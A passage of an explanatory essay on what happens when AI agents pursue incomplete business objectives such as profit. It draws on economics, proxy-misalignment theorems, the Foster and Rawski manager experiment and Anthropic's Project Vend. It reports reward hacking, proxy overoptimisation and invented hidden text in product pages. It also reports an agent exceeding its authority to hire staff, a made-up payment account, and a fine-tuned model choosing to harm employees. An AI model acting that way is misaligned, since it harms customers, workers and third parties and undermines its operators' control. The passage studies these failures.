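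However, the profit goal has an advantage in handling reputation. Once the agent knows to count lost future sales, it can estimate them from evidence about customers. It doesn't have to learn how much the founder cares about her customers' opinion of the firm, unless she cares for reasons besides money.

### What a share price can settle

A listed company can in principle use its share price to settle all these questions. Investors pay less for a company if they expect it to be fined or lose customers, and they weigh distant profits against immediate ones. They also demand compensation for risks they cannot spread across many investments. Maximising the share price would therefore be a much better instruction than maximising this month's profit.

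A company's share price can reflect only what investors know, and they know almost nothing about the decisions an agent makes every hour. If a company is worth $10 billion, a refund policy that costs it $50,000 changes its value by 0.0005%, far less than the share price moves on an ordinary day. The agent would have to use an internal estimate of long-run value instead, and someone would have to choose the estimate's time horizon and how it allows for risk.

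The founder's shop has no share price, and neither do partnerships, cooperatives and most family firms. She could ask a valuer what a buyer would pay for the shop, which would help if she intended to sell. But a buyer with many other investments would consider the air fryers a better gamble than she does.

A share price can also be the wrong goal when firms have market power. Vravosinos observes that if a firm's shareholders also own its competitors, a manager who wants to maximise shareholder value will not maximise the firm's own profit. An investor who owned both the kitchenware shop and its main rival would want neither to undercut the other, even if the shop could earn more by cutting its prices. Customers would pay higher prices as a result, so this is not an argument that firms should behave this way. Jensen himself claims that maximising firms' value maximises social welfare only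 when there is no monopoly and there are no externalities (effects on people who have no part in a transaction).

### Harms that money cannot undo

Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's premise that, in many public companies, executives should serve the shareholders. But they reject his conclusion that executives should therefore maximize the company's market value. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for fair-trade coffee or an electric car. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to reduce pollution by $120 wouldn't want a company she owns to do the same.

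In their model, a firm can choose a clean action or a dirty one. The dirty action earns more but does damage d to other people. Each shareholder puts a weight λ between 0 and 1 on that damage, and votes for the clean action if

π_clean > π_dirty − λd

where π is profit. Suppose the clean action earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage. A shareholder votes for the clean action if her λ is above 5/6. The firm's market value is $50 higher if it chooses the dirty action, so maximising market value goes against her wishes.

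Friedman argues that she should take the profit and use it to do good. This works when the harm is separable from the profit. If she and the other shareholders could repair the $60 of damage for $20, they would do better to let the firm earn $150, pay for the repair and keep $130. Hart and Zingales argue that many harms are not separable. Their main example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but stopping the sales might well be more efficient. The founder has the same problem with her strict refund policy, which earns her an extra $3,000 a month that she can't use to undo the way the shop treated its customers.

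Market prices may not reveal this kind of concern. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so a shareholder might vote against pollution yet pay full price for shares in a company that pollutes. A bidder who cares only about money could then offer $120 for a clean company worth $100, make it dirty, and own a company worth $150. The small shareholders would sell, because each would know that her decision hardly affected the outcome. A bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once it was clean. Hart and Zingales call this tendency an amoral drift, though they accept that legal changes have weakened it in the United States.

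They support their assumption about responsibility with experiments in which people avoided situations that called for a generous choice. In one, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call. These experiments are only indirect evidence about investors. If many people do refuse to own shares in companies that do harm, share prices will reflect some of their concern. Either way, a share price is a poor way for an agent to find out what shareholders think of a particular harm. Hart and Zingales (2022) report in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders have pressed companies much more on environmental and social issues in recent years, sometimes for actions that may lower market value.

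### The case for keeping to profit

Someone on Jensen's side could reply that governments should tax or forbid harms to outsiders and leave firms to make money within those rules. Hart and Zingales doubt that politics works well enough for this. They add that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into a regulation. But these aims are probably just as hard to write into an agent's instructions.

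Jensen's side has a better argument based on accountability. If a manager misses a profit target, the owners can see it in the accounts. A manager who pursues the owners' broader welfare can defend almost any decision, even one that mainly benefits himself, by pointing to one of their concerns. Hart and Zingales call this a legitimate worry. An AI agent may have no desire to benefit itself, but the founder would still struggle to check its work. If it refunded a doubtful $200 claim and explained that she values kindness, she could not easily tell whether it had understood her or been careless.

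Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits*, this seems safe because shareholders who care only about profit will reject any proposal that reduces it, and managers cannot impose social aims of their own. However, Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, market value could be the best practical goal. They know of no evidence that this is so, but offer little evidence against it.

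Votes also work only for harms that somebody has already named. Walmart's shareholders could debate magazines because everyone knew the shops sold them. The founder and the finance director could not have voted on hidden text in product pages before the agent came up with it. For the shop, profit over several years, with a few named exceptions and a limit on risk, is probably a better instruction than "increase profit" or "do what we would want". It covers most pricing and purchasing decisions fairly well. It fails when the owners value an input for its own sake, the input has little effect on profit, and nobody has thought to name it.

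### Disagreement inside the firm

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann, cited by Hart and Zingales, argues that giving votes to shareholders works well partly because they all want more profit. Managers and staff have more varied aims. Only seven of the twelve Seagate executives Keeney interviewed mentioned significant profits, and an employee who owns a few shares may reasonably prefer a pay rise to a dividend.

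The founder and her colleagues have already seen that majority votes on three refund policies can form a cycle, with each policy losing to another. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule fully solves this problem. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required the group to prefer one option to another whenever everyone in it does, and to rank any two options based only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet these requirements make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

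A points system shows what a firm gives up by relaxing one of the requirements. Five managers each give two points to their favourite policy, one to the next and none to the last. Three rank the policies lenient, standard, strict, and two rank them standard, strict, lenient. The standard policy wins with seven points, against six for the lenient and two for the strict. Without the strict policy, which no manager put first, the lenient policy beats the standard one by three votes to two. An agent that lists the options for its managers can therefore change their decision by adding one that has no chance of winning.

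Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. The managers could avoid it by stating how many dollars each policy is worth to them and adding up the amounts. But those amounts are hard to state truthfully, people have an incentive to exaggerate them, and a dollar usually means more to a warehouse worker than to the finance director. Alternatively, the founder can make herself the dictator, as the owner of a small firm often does. This gives the agent a consistent goal, but it includes her colleagues' wishes only as far as she knows and cares about them.

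People who cannot agree on a complete ranking may still agree on part of it, for example that A is better than both B and C. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, recommend that an AI system at least respect that part. Everyone at the shop may agree that it should never raise prices in an emergency but disagree about restocking fees. The agent can follow the shared judgement at once and leave the fees until someone with authority decides. Korinek and Balwit expect smaller groups to agree on more, so a shop with four managers should be able to give its agent a fuller ranking than a large corporation could.

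### People outside the firm

An agent may serve everyone in the firm and still harm people outside it. Korinek and Balwit therefore distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with society's and take account of everyone it affects. Direct alignment can fail when the operator identifies her goals, when she conveys them to the system, or when the system translates them into actions. Social alignment also requires deciding what the wider group wants.

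The same behaviour can be a failure of either kind. In one example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged, and it also makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays him, direct alignment failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and doesn't change course, the system is doing what he wants at society's expense.

Suppose the founder, after careful thought, values the sleep of each of the eight neighbouring households at only $25 a week, or $200 in total. The night courier saves the shop $300 a week, so she will keep it, and so will an agent that understands her perfectly. But if each household would pay $60 a week for its own sleep, the neighbours lose $480 a week so that the shop can save $300. Asking the founder more questions cannot correct this, because the agent already has her preferences right.

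A socially aligned agent can still cause some harm to others. When the shop cuts its prices, its rivals lose sales, but most societies permit this because customers benefit. Korinek and Balwit count a corporation's AI system as socially aligned even if it hurts competitors badly, as long as it follows the rules that society broadly agrees on.

A tax would work for the lorry. If the town charged the shop $60 a week for each household the courier woke, the night service would cost $480 to save $300, and an agent whose only objective was profit would go back to the day courier. Complete markets would have had a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that markets are complete only if people can trade effects on third parties as well as ordinary goods, so the shop would have had to pay the neighbours for disturbing their sleep.

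Korinek and Balwit also favour imposing some rules directly on AI systems. One reason is that a rule may be easier to enforce on an algorithm than on people. In lending, for example, they say it was harder to establish bias in individual loan officers than it is in an algorithm. Another reason is that well-meaning operators overlook things. A rule that every retail agent must avoid night collections in residential streets would help founders who forgot about their neighbours, as well as restraining those who don't care about them.

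## What follows when an AI optimises an incomplete objective

A goal of profit over several years, with a few named exceptions and a limit on risk, still omits some things the founder values. The harm this does depends on how hard the agent pursues the goal and what it gives up in doing so. Firms had this problem long before they used AI, because they often pay people for whichever part of their work is easiest to measure.

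### Paying people for part of their work

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes an insurance company's claims division. The company wanted to pay claims accurately, and measured this by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but often kept quiet when they received too much. The company also tracked how many claims its staff paid within two days, which discouraged them from writing to doctors for clarification. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

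The company's pay rises made matters worse. Outstanding employees got 5%, ordinary ones 4%, and even those guilty of gross negligence got 3%, so making careless payments reduced an employee's rise by two percentage points at most. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise, so the company got good attendance instead of the good performance it hoped for.

Kerr blames such results partly on managers, who like simple, quantifiable standards, and partly on some kinds of work being more visible than others. He also suspects that some organisations are getting what they secretly want. Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that seems inconsistent with the official goal may be sensible.

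Kerr's cases show that the problem is common, but not how much of the bad behaviour the rewards caused. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. In 1993, 570 of the 598 completed cases ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may well have influenced the psychiatrists, but people probably start such proceedings mostly when someone really is unwell.

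In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) work out when a strong incentive does more harm than good. In their model, a worker divides his attention among several tasks, and his employer can measure only some of them. He will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks. A bonus makes him work more, but he moves his attention to the tasks that earn it.

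Suppose a clerk at the kitchenware shop will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. She spends t₁ hours reading refund claims carefully, which the founder cannot measure, and t₂ hours closing them, which the founder can measure. The value of the day's work is t₁ × t₂, because closing claims that nobody has read is worthless. On that wage she spends four hours on each task, and the value is 16. With a bonus for every claim she closes, she works ten hours but does no careful reading, and the value is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is better than any bonus proportional to measured performance, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They use this to explain why contracts for remodelling a house seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, since the owner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard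 to measure.

The bonus is so harmful because the two tasks interact. If the value of the clerk's day were t₁ + t₂, the bonus would raise it from 8 to 10, and the founder would only have to ask whether two more hours of work were worth the burden on the clerk.

Tasks may also compete only partly. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus b on the measured task reduces to

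b = v₁ − d·v₂

where v₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If v₁ is $20, v₂ is $30 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is $5. If the two tasks help each other, so that d is −0.5, it is $35.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for the model in how firms pay people. Managers of chain-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit, whereas franchisees who run nearly identical restaurants keep at least 90% of their sales. According to the model, a franchisee already has a reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value because he owns it. A strong bonus for this year's sales would lead a salaried manager, who has no such stake, to neglect that long-term value.

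Weakening the incentive does not work in the same way for an AI agent. If the shop divides every reward in a reinforcement learner's formula by ten, the same behaviour still earns the most reward, and any input the formula omits still has a weight of zero. A low bonus works for the clerk because she has other reasons to do her job well. The defaults a language model learned in training are similar to those reasons, but the founder can't be sure how closely the model will follow them when her instruction conflicts with them.

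### What happens to omitted inputs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent that has no such defaults. The principal cares about L inputs, and her utility rises with each of them. The proxy objective covers only J of these inputs (J < L) and rises with each one it covers. Raising any input uses up limited resources, so only some combinations of inputs are feasible. Each input has a minimum level. The agent gradually changes the state of the world, passing only through feasible states, and raises the proxy objective as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the agent as a black box.

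Their first theorem is that if the agent settles at a final state, every omitted input will be at its lowest possible level there. If the agent had stopped while supplier reliability, an omitted input, was still a little above its minimum, it could have let reliability slip further and used the resources saved to raise sales. That would have increased the proxy objective, so this could not have been its final state.

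The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason for this. The agent neglects the suppliers because looking after them uses resources that could go to something in its objective.

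*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends Russell's remark with a theorem from linear programming. If the objective is linear and the feasible options form a convex region with straight edges, at least one corner of the region is a best option. However, an input that the objective omits need not be at its extreme in a corner. Suppose the shop has ten hours of staff time to divide between sales and goodwill, but only enough customers to fill six hours of selling. An agent that maximises sales has no use for the other four hours and may leave them for goodwill. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this case by assuming that more of an input in the proxy is always better and that only resources limit it.

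### Four inputs at the kitchenware shop

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that recommends content to its users. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two of these the company includes in the proxy, its utility eventually falls below its starting level.

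The kitchenware shop is a similar example, though the figures here are illustrative and don't come from their paper. The founder cares about margin, sales, customers' goodwill and the reliability of her suppliers. None can fall below 0, and their squares can again add up to at most 100. The shop begins at (1, 1, 7, 7), with happy customers, reliable suppliers and very little income. She tells the agent to maximise margin plus sales. Suppose it raises these two equally and lets the other two fall equally to stay within the limit.

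| Margin and sales, each | Goodwill and reliability, each | Proxy objective | Utility if a sum | Utility if a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 369 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

If the founder reviews the agent's work at any time before it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), she will find that it has made her better off. She may reasonably conclude that she gave it a good objective and supervise it less. But every step past (5, 5, 5, 5) makes her worse off, although neither the objective nor the agent has changed. At first the shop has goodwill to spare, so lowering goodwill and reliability from 7 to 6.4 is enough to raise margin and sales from 1 to 3. By the end, the agent gives up the last unit of both goodwill and reliability to raise margin and sales by only 0.07 each.

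The proxy objective reaches 99% of its maximum at (7, 7, 1, 1), where the founder's utility equals its starting value. She ends up worse off than if she had never used the agent only if it optimises the proxy beyond this point.

Omitting goodwill does much more harm when the inputs to her utility interact. If her utility is the sum of the inputs, high margins and sales make up for most of the lost goodwill, and she ends with 14.1 instead of 16, a loss of about 12%. If it is their product, she ends with zero, the lowest feasible value, because high margins and sales are worth nothing without goodwill.

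The inputs in this product are complements, but omitting an input does less harm when the others can substitute for it. For example, an agent that maximised only Woodward-Clyde's retained earnings would have neglected nine other attributes, each of which mattered less when earnings were high.

### Losses without a limit

The agent could do only limited damage at the shop because no input could fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers inputs that can fall much further. They prove that the agent will push utility below any given level, however bad, if an omitted input can fall far enough.

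This requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set, which here essentially means that they do not go on forever in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.

The proof considers the set of feasible states that give the principal at least some chosen level of utility. Because this set is compact, the proxy objective reaches a maximum at some state within it. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted input and use the freed resources to raise an input in the proxy. The new state is feasible and scores higher on the proxy than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, where the principal's utility is below the chosen level. An agent that keeps raising the proxy therefore has to leave the set eventually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the condition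 fails, an agent can raise some proxy objective as far as possible while the principal's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Suppose the shop's agent can always earn $1,000 by giving up one more point of goodwill, and that losing n points does the founder 10n² dollars of harm. At 50 points the agent has earned $50,000 and done $25,000 of harm, so she is $25,000 better off. At 100 points the gain and the harm cancel, and at 200 she is $200,000 worse off. If goodwill can fall by at most 80 points, she ends up $16,000 ahead even though the agent has pushed it to its minimum. The condition would also fail if each lost point always did exactly $1,000 of harm, because the agent could then trade goodwill for money forever without making her worse off.

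In practice, the condition tends to hold when people care more about something as it becomes scarce, or when each further gain takes more resources than the last. Both are common in business. An unlimited loss is less realistic, since the founder's own financial losses normally end with the shop's bankruptcy. The theorem is therefore more useful to her for identifying where losses come from than for predicting how large they will be.

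### Inputs that help each other

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every input competes with the others for resources, so neglecting an input left out of the objective always lets the agent increase something the objective includes. This assumption is too strong for many businesses. Customers who trust a shop buy more from it, so an agent that pursues long-term profit will protect goodwill up to a point.

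In the four-input example, suppose the agent's estimate of future profit gives goodwill and supplier reliability half the weight of margin and sales. The agent will stop at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2). The founder's utility rises from 16 to 19.0 if it is the sum of the four inputs, or from 49 to 400 if it is their product. She would still prefer (5, 5, 5, 5), but she does fairly well with a rough measure of what she cares about. This supports using profit over several years as the goal, except where an input hardly affects profit.

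Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report a related objection from Neth's review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. Neth finds the result insightful, but points out that a proxy objective can respond to every input and still be simpler than the principal's true utility. Cross and colleagues model such proxies and find a condition under which some are still catastrophic, so including every input does not guarantee safety. For example, if the agent gave goodwill and reliability a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.5, it would reduce both to 0.07, and the founder's utility would be 14.3 as a sum or 0.25 as a product.

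Adding an input to the objective can even do harm if the principal wants that input only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designer also rewards it with M/20 for each period it spends at a useful intermediate step. If M is 100 and each cycle takes 1,000 periods, pursuing the real goal earns about 0.1 per period, while staying at the intermediate step earns 5, so the agent stays there. The founder might similarly reward her agent for good reviews because they lead to orders, and get an agent that spends its time collecting reviews.

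### How hard the agent optimises

Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern an agent that maximises the proxy objective. Real agents may stop well short of the maximum because they overlook options, run out of time or lack the authority to go further.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a loophole in its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) acknowledges that most earlier examples were benign and that designers could typically fix the objective, but argues that this changes when agents become much more capable. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment and chooses the best possible policy for a fixed proxy objective that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but such an agent tends to produce a catastrophe unless its designer gives it an impractically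 large amount of information about what she wants.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a code change accepted, so it can hardly damage the grid. Only a very competent agent could do that. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. At the kitchenware shop, an agent that could raise the proxy objective only to 10 would be ideal, while one that could raise it to 14.1 would be worse than having no agent.

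If this is right, replacing an AI model with a more capable one can turn a good instruction into a bad one. The founder may have used the same two-word instruction for a year with excellent results because her old model never found the most profitable ways to treat customers and suppliers badly. That is a good reason to review an agent's instructions whenever the model behind it changes. But the theorem describes a perfect optimiser, and experiments are needed to find out how far present agents push a business goal.

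Cross and colleagues ask how accurate an agent's values must be to rule out the worst results. In one of their models, the world has a finite number of possible states, and training guarantees only that the agent misjudges no more than a certain share of them. If people regard no state as perfect, a single misjudged state can cause a catastrophe. Their example is a railway junction that an AI system can leave in any of four states. The system values three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. An agent that optimises weakly will usually choose one of the other three, but as it becomes more powerful it will choose the collision almost every time.

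If people regard some outcomes as perfect, the agent can make more mistakes before a catastrophe is certain. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for the shop and the founder considers 100 of them perfect. A catastrophe would be certain only if the agent undervalued all 100 and also overvalued one of the worst plans, which makes 101 mistakes. An incomplete goal is therefore less dangerous when many outcomes would satisfy the founder completely.

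Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic set of values can pass the test, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. A developer who gets one plan in a thousand wrong is much more likely to slightly misjudge a mediocre plan than to rate the worst one highest. However, a strong optimiser searches for the plans its objective rates highest, including any rated too highly by mistake.

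### When an incomplete goal is harmless

An incomplete objective is safe if the agent can't change the omitted inputs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this for a proxy that equals the principal's true utility with every omitted input fixed at its present level. As long as those inputs don't change, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

Holding omitted inputs constant is safe, but it may leave the agent with little to do. If the agent must keep goodwill and reliability at 7 in the four-input example, the squares of margin and sales can add up to only 2, and (1, 1) is already the best it can do. The method therefore works best when the firm is wasting something, because the agent can then improve results without taking anything from customers or suppliers. Limiting an agent's effects on things that nobody has listed is also difficult in practice.

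The agent can also safely take small steps if its objective contains the right inputs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an input as roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. At the shop's starting point, if utility is a sum, margin and sales are each seven times as sensitive as goodwill and reliability. They prove in their third theorem that if the objective includes the most sensitive inputs and the agent wastes nothing, any change near the starting point that raises the objective also raises utility. The founder would have to stop the agent or update its objective before it went too far from that point.

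The assumption that the agent wastes nothing is essential. A wasteful agent might destroy a lot of goodwill for a tiny increase in sales. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the principal can do no better against the worst such agent than to switch it off immediately. The founder must also know which inputs are the most sensitive. She can compare margin with goodwill, but not with a dormant input.

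Omitted inputs may also have a floor that stops them falling far. If contracts and consumer law prevented the agent from reducing goodwill or reliability below 4, it would end at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4). The founder's utility would be 19.7 as a sum or 544 as a product, close to the best she could get. A legal ban on night collections would set such a floor for the neighbours' sleep.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) says that a fixed objective is suitable only when people can reasonably be expected to state, completely and correctly, all their goals that are relevant to what the machine can do. A firm can often meet this condition by limiting what the machine can do. An agent that only chooses the cheapest of three approved suppliers of identical cardboard boxes needs no instructions about goodwill or the neighbours, but it would need them if it could also change the delivery times.

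## How AI agents given business goals have behaved

An agent that only chooses between three approved suppliers of cardboard boxes can do little harm. Researchers and companies have given other AI agents much wider powers, mostly in simulations but sometimes in real shops. The theorems on incomplete goals assume an agent with no aims beyond its objective, but a language model acquires many other aims in training, so we need trials to learn how it treats what its instructions leave out. As with the founder's refused refunds, an agent in these trials may behave badly because its instructions omitted an input, because it overrode a known limit, or because it was incompetent.

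### An AI manager's trade-offs

In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, act as a firm's manager. It made 1,000 decisions about wages, prices or spending on benefits to society, choosing from two to five options each time. They told the model how many dollars each option would yield for shareholders, employees, consumers and society. In one decision, a wage of $7.07 gave shareholders $2,029 and employees $446, while a wage of $8.19 gave shareholders $1,486 and employees $989. Consumers and society received the same amounts at either wage.

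Foster and Rawski then estimated the utility function that best explained the choices. They assumed a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a form that economists often use for trade-offs:

U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each W is the gain to one group, and the weights θ add up to 1. The substitution parameter ρ determines how the groups' gains interact. When ρ is 1, the function is a weighted sum, so another dollar for employees is worth the same however much the shareholders gain. When ρ is below 1, that dollar is worth more when the shareholders gain more, and the manager favours an even spread of gains. The function approaches a weighted product as ρ approaches 0. As ρ falls further below 0, the function depends more and more on the group that gains least, and in the limit it depends on that group alone.

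Suppose plan A gives shareholders $1,600 and employees $400, plan B gives each group $900, and the two groups have equal weights. Plan B scores 900 for any ρ. Plan A scores 1,000 if ρ is 1, 900 if it is 0.5, and about 800 if it is close to 0. A manager with a low ρ therefore chooses plan B, giving up $200 in total to avoid the uneven result.

For four inputs, the CES function has five constants, compared with 15 for the multilinear form. But the CES function, like the multiplicative form, cannot treat some groups as complements and others as substitutes.

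Foster and Rawski first told the model nothing about the firm. They then described an industry and a strategic objective, and presented the firm as for-profit, non-profit, or "symmetric", meaning that it cares equally about all four groups. Finally, they fine-tuned (further trained) three copies of the model, each on 10,000 decisions. They chose a utility function for each copy, and the training made the copy more likely to argue for the option with the highest utility than for a random alternative.

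| Condition | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Described as for-profit | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.17 |
| Described as symmetric | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Described as non-profit | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned for profit | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| *Target* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
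| Fine-tuned, symmetric | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| *Target* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned, non-profit | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| *Target* | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With no description, ρ was 0.79, so the groups' gains interacted only weakly. At that value, plan A would score about 960 and still beat plan B. The for-profit description cut the weights on consumers and society almost to zero but left the weight on employees roughly unchanged. Even so, using the estimates made with that description changes the function's top-ranked wage from $8.19, which led narrowly, to $7.07, the most profitable wage on offer.

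Under the symmetric description, the weights were still unequal and favoured much the same things as before, but ρ fell to 0.44. The model therefore put more emphasis on avoiding uneven results, enough for plan B to beat plan A. A firm that checked only the weights would have missed this change.

Fine-tuning brought the weights closer to their targets, but eight of the twelve still differed significantly from them. The copy trained on profit alone still put 27% of its weight on employees. These figures are less exact than they look, because some options made shareholders lose money, and a negative number raised to a power such as 0.79 has no real value. The estimates presumably depend on how the researchers handled those options.

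### Instructions that the model did not fully follow

Foster told Ivey Business School that AI agents told to maximise shareholders' profit would not offer the lowest wage employees would accept, and that they wrote in their reasoning that offering it would be unethical. The instruction covered everything the firm wanted. If Foster is right, training led the models to add a concern that the firm had told them to set aside.

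But the prompts in the experiment were less clear than this suggests. A sample for-profit prompt combines an instruction to always put shareholders first, in the description of the firm, with an instruction to balance the welfare of all the groups, in the text of the decision. Even a sample prompt with no description of the firm includes the goal of balancing different stakeholders' interests. (A larger Llama model wrote the decision texts, despite an instruction never to suggest which groups to consider.) Some of the weight on employees may therefore come from following one half of a contradictory prompt. Real firms can easily make the same mistake, for instance by giving one agent both a sales target and a customer charter.

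Fine-tuning may also weaken concerns that the firm would want the model to keep. Foster and Rawski asked each version of the model whether to divert a runaway trolley towards two poorly performing employees to save $10,000 of profit. The copy fine-tuned for profit chose to do so in all 20 trials, and the other versions never did. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical across trials, so the trials amount to little more than one answer per version. The result is still worrying because the copy's extra training had covered only wages, prices and social spending.

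Foster and Rawski's slides report wider changes in the fine-tuned copies' answers to personality questionnaires, but these are hard to interpret. The non-profit copy scored lower than the original model on Machiavellianism and narcissism on one questionnaire, but its answers on another moved towards materialism and entitlement.

Describing an organisation's priorities to an AI model probably works better for some decisions than others. *Whose Alignment?* compares how language models and organisations weigh the facts of a case. Stating the organisation's past policy improved models that matched the organisation poorly on European court decisions about the right to a fair trial, but had inconsistent effects on consumer credit decisions. A retailer that writes down its refund policy for an agent should therefore test whether the agent's decisions change.

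### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the shop's stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, while people restocked it. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the goal from the agent's system prompt: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

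This is close to the founder's instruction, but the agent lost money, partly by being too generous to its customers, rather than sacrificing them for money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave some items away, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A customer pointed out that almost all the shop's customers were Anthropic employees and so qualified for the shop's 25% employee discount. The agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but went back to offering them within days.

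Much of this was incompetence. But the discounts probably also came from Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which Anthropic suspects made it far too willing to grant requests. If so, an aim from training overrode the stated goal of profit. The same may have happened when Foster's agents set wages.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It gave the agent better tools for research and record-keeping, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also added a second agent as chief executive, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the new procedures among its most effective changes, but thinks the chief executive may have been a hindrance.

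After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, not just part of it as a discount does. This pattern resembles Kerr's insurance company, where staff did well on what the firm tracked and badly on what it didn't, but the agents' habitual generosity explains it at least as well. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

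Two episodes involved the law. In the first, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and the chief executive then cancelled the plan. In the second, Claudius responded to a report of shoplifting by offering an employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. It backed down when somebody pointed this out. The agents seem to have lacked the relevant information, which a colleague supplied in one sentence each time. Neither account suggests that they recognised the legal limit and decided to ignore it. A longer system prompt could have supplied the same information, but few shopkeepers would foresee the need to mention a law on onion contracts.

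The agents were also easy to manipulate. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* took over the testing, the agents started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. These customers were trying to make the shop fail. Most customers don't, but an agent that handles thousands of refund claims will meet some who do.

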